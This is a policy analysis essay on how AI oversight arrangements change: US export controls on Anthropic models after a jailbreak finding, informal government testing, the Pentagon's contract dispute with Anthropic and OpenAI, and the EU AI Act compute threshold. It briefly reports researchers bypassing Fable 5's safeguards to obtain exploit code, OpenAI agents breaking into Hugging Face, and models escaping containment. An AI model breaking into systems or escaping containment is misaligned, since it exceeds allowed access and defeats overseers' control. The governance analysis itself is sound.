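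On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. It used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell or send abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order came after officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same, and that even its own small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless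 coding requests more often.

Researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls four days later, after a review of the national security concerns.

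So the government can stop a model, at least temporarily, but its power comes from export law. It acted because of a finding by a private company's researchers, after both governments had tested the models and the launch had gone ahead. The testing agreement may still have helped limit the controls to 18 days, because CAISI already knew the models and could compare the two sets of safeguards quickly.

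No published threshold told Anthropic in advance what would bring the controls on, or what would end them. The company complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one, which would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
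- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could obtain the technique.

Such a scale could replace an improvised decision with a predefined trigger. The Amazon finding would score low on the first question if Anthropic is right about the weaker models. But Anthropic proposed the scale just after losing its newest products over a finding it considered minor, and a government might reasonably weigh the questions differently. The draft also mainly guides how companies respond, and doesn't commit a government to leaving a model alone if the score is low.

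Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to any model that would "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security", and to its safeguards. It will give government testers a significant amount of computing power and help from its technical staff, and will notify officials when it finds significant jailbreaks. The condition for early access is a kind of capability threshold, but it is vague, and Anthropic didn't name anyone else to decide when a model meets it.

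IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* presents the early access as part of what Anthropic offered to end the dispute. If that is right, this was a renegotiation under hold-up. The government had the stronger bargaining position because Anthropic had already launched and was losing business each day it was offline.

### The August framework and the end of public reports

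The administration was also working on a more general arrangement. On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, an executive order had called for a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished it by their deadline. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the drafting, but participation in the finished framework was still voluntary.

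The deadline worked well, but what officials produced is much harder to judge because the administration didn't publish the framework. Outsiders don't know what result would count as dangerous or what would happen after one. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the safety measures were secret and that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

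The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre hired a director in April and that he left within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men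 to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be shortly before it announced the May agreements. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Some people think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and OpenAI had already asked policymakers to fund and support it. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. No public text defines a bad result, so in practice whoever the testers report to decides what counts as one, and the government can replace that person without reopening any agreement. Under a treaty or statute with a written threshold, a new supervisor would at least have to justify their decisions by that threshold.

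The Trump administration has become less consistent about relying on companies' goodwill. In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how anyone would monitor it. On 9 October, his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### Britain's access and its interruption

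Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute relies on the goodwill of the leading labs. They also write that its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

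For almost three years, goodwill was enough to give the UK AI Security Institute access to new models. In September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) draws on Politico's report of 24 September, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and wanted to go first "because they're American companies".

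Anthropic seems to have complied. It released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations, and said it was coordinating with the government to expand access. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute.

The official also said that the policy had been to test every new frontier model in the United States first. But in June the British institute took part in testing Fable 5 before its launch, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim unless the Americans had started testing earlier.

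There is a reasonable case for having the two governments test a model one after the other. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them, and each additional organisation that holds it adds to the risk of a leak. But the second tester can easily end up with no time to test before release. If the American tests finish the day before release, the British institute gets one day. It would also be odd to make the British institute wait if the aim is to find flaws quickly, since it is the better funded of the two.

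The request didn't require anyone to break a contract, because the labs had always given the institute access voluntarily. Britain therefore had no claim against the companies. It had none against the United States either, which wasn't a party to the arrangement, so it could only complain to the US government as an ally.

The United States didn't need formal power over the arrangement either, because it had plenty of influence over one side of it. It buys AI from the labs, including through military contracts, and in June it had shown that it could take a company's newest models away from every customer overnight. After that, even its polite requests carried a good deal of weight with the labs.

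Better drafting would have helped only a little. Britain could ask labs to promise to tell it whenever another government asks them to withhold a model, which would have revealed the September request sooner. It could also pass a law making tests a condition of release in Britain, though a lab might respond by releasing late there or not at all. The main gap was in what the two governments had agreed with each other. Their institutes have had a memorandum since 2024, but it didn't prevent the request. Only a US commitment not to obstruct British testing would address the problem directly, and it would work only if the US government kept it.

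The interruption seems to have been short. The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presented the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called it a big win for Britain, which was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. Nobody has published a commitment that the United States won't repeat the request, and even a 17-day interruption could cover a model's entire testing period.

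### Whether informality is worth its price

Informal agreements are quick to make and change. Congress would have needed far longer to pass a law specifying the right tests for 2024, and those tests would have been obsolete by 2026. Informal agreements also encourage candour. Companies give the American centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and they might be much slower to do so if its officials could fine them for what they found. Some of the work has to stay secret anyway. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires people with security clearances, and publishing the results in detail would be a bad idea.

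The centre's more than 40 evaluations are evidence for this view. It had a tiny budget and no statute to compel companies, yet it obtained access to unreleased models from fiercely competitive firms.

No announced term of these agreements requires a company to act on testers' findings. A company can release a model the day after testers conclude it is dangerous, unless another part of the government intervenes under a different law.

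The public also has no way of knowing whether testers ever reached such a conclusion. If they found a serious danger in one of the unreleased models and the company quietly shelved it, outsiders could not distinguish it from a model that passed but was dropped for commercial reasons. If the company ignored the testers' warning and released the model, it would look like an ordinary launch. The American centre has not published any condition that a result could meet, and it has published very little evidence since its reports stopped.

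No public evidence shows that a result from government testing under these agreements has delayed a release. The tests have probably changed some products, since NIST has mentioned improvements and the British institute has found many vulnerabilities. The delays on record had other causes. OpenAI chose to pause Astra, and Anthropic chose to delay Mythos. Fable 5 is the closest to an exception, but the government acted after the release and in response to Amazon's finding. The only recorded role of CAISI's safeguard tests was to support bringing the model back.

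The centre could keep the details of its tests secret and still publish a one-page notice for each model, stating the dates of the tests, whether the testers objected to release, and what the company did in response. The notice would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. It would probably make companies a little less candid, because a public objection would hurt them, but it would also give them some reason to act on the objection.

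Labs have their own reasons to want firmer terms. After losing its models for 18 days under an unwritten standard, Anthropic called for strong regulation that includes a "durable, transparent process" and applies equally to all frontier developers.

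## The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI under binding contracts, unlike the civilian agencies that test models informally. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Seven months later, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its two remaining limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government declared it a risk to national security.

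### How the department reopened the terms

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, often through other companies' platforms. Those companies accepted a usage policy looser than Anthropic's commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

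Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It couldn't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model the department had deployed. For two years, the department raised no security concern about the limits, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force.

The department reopened the terms in autumn 2025. While the two sides were discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". At that stage they were arguably bargaining over a new service. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. He gave it 180 days, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, so the deadline would have fallen in early July.

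The main change was in policy, not in Claude's suitability for the two prohibited uses. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in either use: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported.

An incident in January made the talks harder. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about Claude's role in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, took this as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to this use of Claude. The department had already made its demand months before the operation.

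### A contract with no way to revise its limits

Lin's order doesn't mention any procedure in the contract for revising the limits. In practice, they were loosened when Anthropic agreed to it. During the talks, Anthropic offered to drop most of the remaining limits, but not the last two.

The closest thing to a revision procedure came up at a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin describes this as an offer of flexibility, while Michael saw it as a demand for an approval role in military operations. His objection is understandable, because an officer who must call a supplier during an operation gives the supplier part of the decision. The parties could have avoided this by agreeing in advance on exceptions for whole classes of mission.

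On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

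Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose that ban.

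When talks to change a contract fail, the old terms usually continue or the buyer ends the contract and goes elsewhere. The department could have done the latter and got the terms it wanted from another supplier, though it would have had to go through a transition. Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

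The government instead imposed measures that were much worse for Anthropic than losing the contract. The company estimated that together they would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had some bargaining power because the department needed months to replace Claude, but only the government could punish the other side for refusing. The two sides were still negotiating when Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

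### When a model becomes reliable enough

Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, depends on the state of the technology. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but argued that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. A more reliable model would remove this restriction, whereas safety frameworks add restrictions as models become more capable.

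A limit of this kind needs a test for when it lapses, and neither side appears to have proposed one. Lin describes three months of emails and draft clauses without mentioning a maximum error rate, a trial or an outside evaluator. Anthropic offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, which might have led to a test, but Amodei wrote that the department hadn't accepted the offer.

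Without a test for when its models were good enough, Anthropic would have decided that itself and could have put off the decision indefinitely. The department had good reason to dislike that. But under "all lawful uses", the department would have made the decision, subject only to existing law and its own rules.

General measures of AI progress can't settle the matter. METR's time horizons use a 50% success rate, which is far too low for a weapon that chooses targets. But those horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so a judgement about today's models could easily be out of date before a two-year contract ends.

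A better clause might have set a maximum rate of wrongly identified targets in realistic trials, named an independent evaluator, and required a new trial for each model. The department already tested every Claude model before deployment, so it could have built on that testing.

The surveillance limit works differently because better models strengthen the case for it. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up. A new statute would be the natural trigger for revising this limit. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by ASIS International, wrote that Anthropic would probably be "far more comfortable" selling to the military if Congress had legislated on both subjects.

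### OpenAI's contract: frozen and moving references

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but declared three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers suspected the safeguards were weak, because Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic.

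How strong a contract's prohibitions are depends partly on how it refers to law. A *frozen* reference means the rule as it stood on a particular date, while a *moving* reference means the rule as it currently stands, including any later changes. Suppose a contract prohibits every use that a Pentagon directive prohibits, and two years later the Pentagon loosens the directive. The old prohibition still binds the department if the reference is frozen, but if it is moving, the contract's prohibition loosens too, without renegotiation.

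A moving reference can also make a contract stricter. If Congress banned agencies from buying location data, the ban would immediately become part of the contract's standard. It matters who can change the rule, because Congress isn't a party to the contract but the department is. A moving reference to the department's own policy lets the department change its obligations without the other party's agreement.

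OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes to those rules won't loosen the contract, but the published clauses only partly support this.

| Published wording | Type of reference | If the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| "all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law" | Moving | The range of permitted uses changes with the law |
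| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Moving | The limit shrinks if those rules stop requiring human control |
| Testing of autonomous systems under Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023" | Probably frozen | The 2023 testing standard remains |
| Private information handled under the Fourth Amendment, named surveillance statutes, an executive order and "applicable DoD directives" | Mostly moving | The standard changes with them |

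Only the directive on testing carries the date of a particular version. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" just identify the statutes, which Congress has amended many times. The most important weapons limit depends on law and policy cited without dates, so the department could weaken it by rewriting its policy, unless a law or regulation still required human control. Unpublished clauses might tie the contract to particular versions of more of these rules. If they don't, OpenAI's assurance overstates what its contract guarantees.

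OpenAI and the department amended the agreement by 2 March, three days after reaching it. The Intercept (2026) reports that the change followed widespread criticism of the agreement's vague terms. The new text prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This directly covers Amodei's example, and because the amendment names the prohibited conduct, it depends less on what the law allows. But it still opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room to argue about information the system gathers incidentally.

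The amendment also came with something close to a reopener. OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), won't use the service, and that supplying them would require a new agreement. The department would therefore have to negotiate with OpenAI to extend the service to those agencies, and OpenAI could refuse. The department also planned a working group with AI companies to discuss emerging capabilities, but OpenAI doesn't describe it as having any power to change the contract.

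OpenAI also kept technical controls that Anthropic never had. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own safety systems, and has security-cleared staff involved. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't cover. If the contract works as OpenAI describes, these controls probably protect its red lines better than the references to law do. They also give OpenAI more power than Anthropic had to change how its system behaves while the military is using it, even though one of the department's first arguments against Anthropic was that it might interfere in this way.

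### Who should set the limits

The government's case starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not Amodei. If the law permits a military operation, a supplier that forbids it is making national policy without a mandate. Separate limits from each supplier would also be hard to manage, because a commander would have to know which company's model was inside each tool. Phrases like "mass surveillance" are open to interpretation, and a dispute over their meaning could arise during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

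The companies' case starts with their freedom to decide what to sell. A customer that dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy from someone else, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Developers also know how their models fail, and Anthropic told the department that it based its proposals on that knowledge. "Any lawful use" isn't fully neutral, because the executive branch writes many of the directives and orders that determine what the military may lawfully do. Anthropic says it never objected to a particular operation, and it accepts that military decisions belong to the military. OpenAI states the same two limits as Anthropic and told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply-chain risk.

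The government's argument is a good reason to insist on its own terms and to end the contract if a supplier won't accept them, but not to punish the supplier. Ending the contract would have kept military decisions with elected officials and left Anthropic free to refuse a sale.

### Two courts and the position in late 2026

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation under this law and the wider bans were illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Instead, it argued that the company might tamper with a future version, and cited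 a loss of trust.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and that the majority held it requires no bad motive. The majority reasoned that the department can't keep using old versions of Claude forever, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new one.

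At the hearing in May, two of the judges cited the technology's unpredictability as a possible reason for the supply-risk label. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had cited much the same unpredictability when it argued for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. This may be the most important part of the ruling for anyone renegotiating a government contract, because it means a supplier that rejects new terms can lose access to other defence work as well as the contract. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and risking designation. OpenAI would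 be in that position if the department asked it to give up its red lines.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

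*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic. The rest was due to follow by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon won't have to start using Claude again.

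## The EU AI Act and other laws with a computing-power threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI could bargain with the Pentagon because their limits were terms of a contract. A law binds developers whether or not they agree to it, and only lawmakers, or someone they authorise, can change it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies mainly on computing power to identify the most powerful models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced or most widely used models.

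### How the 10²⁵ line works

Article 51 of the Act treats compute as evidence of capability. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models so far. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to accept the argument.

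The Commission can also designate a model below the computing-power threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The compute trigger gives early warning because developers plan their computing budgets long before they finish training. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Models released under an open licence also lose their exemption from some of the Act's paperwork if they are above the threshold.

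These duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. The presumption has therefore been triggered without anyone having to agree on how capable any model was.

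### A duty to update, with no date

Negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023 and expected it to become outdated. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

The Commission would do this by *delegated act*, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law under a power granted by the legislature. The procedure is quick by the standards of EU law. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If neither objects, the change takes effect without a vote in its favour.

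The word "shall" obliges the Commission to update the threshold only when an update is necessary, and the Commission itself judges whether it is. In its questions and answers, the Commission says that it "may" update the threshold.

An earlier dispute shows that a legal duty to act is easier to enforce when it has a deadline. An EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals, by delegated act, by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and Sweden sued. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, but the criteria still took until 2017. A government that sued over Article 51 would first have to convince judges that an update was necessary. Judges usually give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions like this.

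Paragraph 3 also does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It lists two developments that might justify a change. More efficient hardware makes 10²⁵ FLOP cheaper, so more developers exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute.

### The count of models above the line

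Secondary reports give conflicting counts of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, partly because developers rarely publish their training compute. According to *Data on AI Models*, by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained at this scale, in March 2023. Developers announced roughly two more a month during 2024, and by June 2025 the total was over 30.

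Epoch AI's detailed list, which runs to about the same date, contains 33 models from a dozen developers, counting different versions of a model as one. It leaves out another 22 that Epoch thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. Where developers disclosed too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimated compute from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. So the total could easily be wrong by several models in either direction.

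The Commission knew early that the threshold was out of date. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* on 30 July 2025 that the Commission would meet with member states on 18 September to brief them on its plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the change separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

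No update to the threshold followed. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* on 9 April 2026 that the Commission still hadn't committed to one, though experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

The threshold appears to have been unchanged in early December 2026, four months after enforcement began. On 16 November, the AI Office presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but there is no sign that this has led to a delegated act.

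The duty to update the threshold has therefore never led to a change, and it has probably failed rather than simply gone untested. Epoch estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. A threshold that had grown at that rate since December 2023 would now be about 85 times as high. In the Commission's defence, companies had spent a year preparing for enforcement under the old figure, and a last-minute change would have penalised those that prepared early. That could justify waiting a few months in 2026, but it doesn't explain why the July 2025 plan produced no update.

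### Too many models and too few

Critics make two complaints about the line, and a higher number would answer only one of them.

First, the threshold catches too many ordinary models. Epoch's list includes Inflection-2, Mistral Large and the Saudi oil company Aramco's Metabrain, all just over 10²⁵ FLOP. It also includes xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 46 times the threshold. The Act puts the same extra duties on all of them. In its questions and answers, the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" were developing systemic-risk models, far fewer than the dozen on Epoch's list.

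*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. If the AI Office had to supervise 200 models, it would have less time for the ten that most needed supervision.

Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, would limit the number of covered models only temporarily. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Roughly 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by June 2025, so on the main projection a tenfold increase would delay growth in the number of covered models by about a year and a half. The paper concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds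 must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

A threshold could also adjust itself, for example by covering any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Epoch's median projection is that such a rule would cover only 11 notable models in 2030. But a developer wouldn't know whether its next model was covered until it knew what its rivals were training. A model that was still dangerous could also drop out of the rules because another developer had built a bigger one.

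The second complaint is that the threshold misses capable models trained with less compute. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all below 10²⁵. Such models get much of their ability from working through a problem at length when someone uses them, and that computing doesn't count towards the threshold. R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests in January 2025, but it isn't on Epoch's list of 33 either.

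Raising the threshold would exempt more of these models, while lowering it would cover still more ordinary ones. No single number satisfies both groups of critics, because the relationship between compute and capability keeps shifting. Draft treaties that would cap training compute have the same problem. The Act addresses it by letting the Commission designate models by capability, so a sensible update would raise the threshold and rely more on designation.

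### Has the Commission designated anyone?

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on capability grounds. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, and it does not seem to have published one. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again every six months if the Commission keeps the designation.

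The European Commission can consider criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools. It has also said that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for the kind of model used in AI agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

In June 2026, ten months after the duties for models began to apply, the European Commission appointed the members of the panel that can raise an alert, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects, but it had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models escaped containment.

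Those requests show why the missing designations matter less for now. The most capable models were trained with far more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the Act covers their developers without a designation. Designation will matter when a smaller developer trains a comparably dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, and nobody has tested whether the Commission would notice in time.

### The scheduled reviews

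Other parts of the EU's rules do have review dates. The table includes the threshold for comparison.

| Subject | Review | Reviewer | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compute threshold | No date | Commission | A delegated act |
| Banned practices and the list of high-risk uses | Every year | Commission | New legislation for the bans; a delegated act for many changes to the list |
| The whole Act | By August 2029, then every four years | Commission | A report, with proposals to amend the Act if necessary |
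| The Code of Practice for general-purpose models | At least every two years | AI Office | A new text that developers may sign |
| Each signatory's own safety framework | At least every year | The developer | A revised framework |

Article 112 of the Act sets the yearly and four-yearly reviews. The yearly review doesn't cover the compute threshold, which will probably go out of date faster than anything else in the Act. At the pace of AI progress METR has measured, four years is far too long to wait for a review of the threshold.

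The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties on models. Companies that don't sign must prove their compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information. The European Commission says the AI Office may update the Code in response to new technology or risks, and will review it at least every two years. The first review is therefore due by July 2027.

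Each update to the Code needs signatories' fresh consent, so the AI Office will invite them to sign the revised text. They can also withdraw at any time. A company that dislikes a stricter version can therefore decline it, though it would lose some of the regulatory convenience that made signing attractive. This gives developers bargaining power over every revision, and that power grows as more of them threaten to leave.

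The yearly assessments come closest to keeping pace with the technology. Signatories with systemic-risk models must check whether their framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. They also define risk tiers and estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. An accurate forecast would give the AI Office months to prepare. But the developer sets both the tiers and the forecast, so it can postpone an inconvenient date by setting a high threshold for the next tier.

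The AI Office can at least comment on what developers write. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it discussed clauses like OpenAI's that let a company relax its safeguards because a rival has. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is well short of a ban, but it is more than any outsider could require when the frameworks were purely voluntary.

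### Moving the dates by legislation

The EU left the threshold unchanged but amended other parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation went through the slower ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must both approve a text.

It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

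According to the regulation, the high-risk rules were postponed because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were national authorities and assessment procedures. AI capabilities had little to do with the delay. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the rules start to apply a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and by fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped this trigger and kept the fixed dates. This gave companies certainty about when the rules will apply, but if the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless the EU passes another law.

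Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo sees the main problem as the Act demanding too much of high-risk systems, which a later date doesn't fix. That is a fair criticism of a delay presented as simplification. Still, some delay was hard to avoid once the standards were late, because companies can't sensibly build to standards that don't exist yet.

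Oddly, the harder procedure produced a result in under eight months, while the easier one had produced nothing in more than two years. This is probably because inaction had different consequences in each case. If lawmakers had done nothing, expensive duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for companies that weren't ready. The new regulation appeared in the EU's official journal nine days before that date. If the Commission does nothing about the 10²⁵ threshold, it stays in force and the problems build up gradually, a few models at a time.

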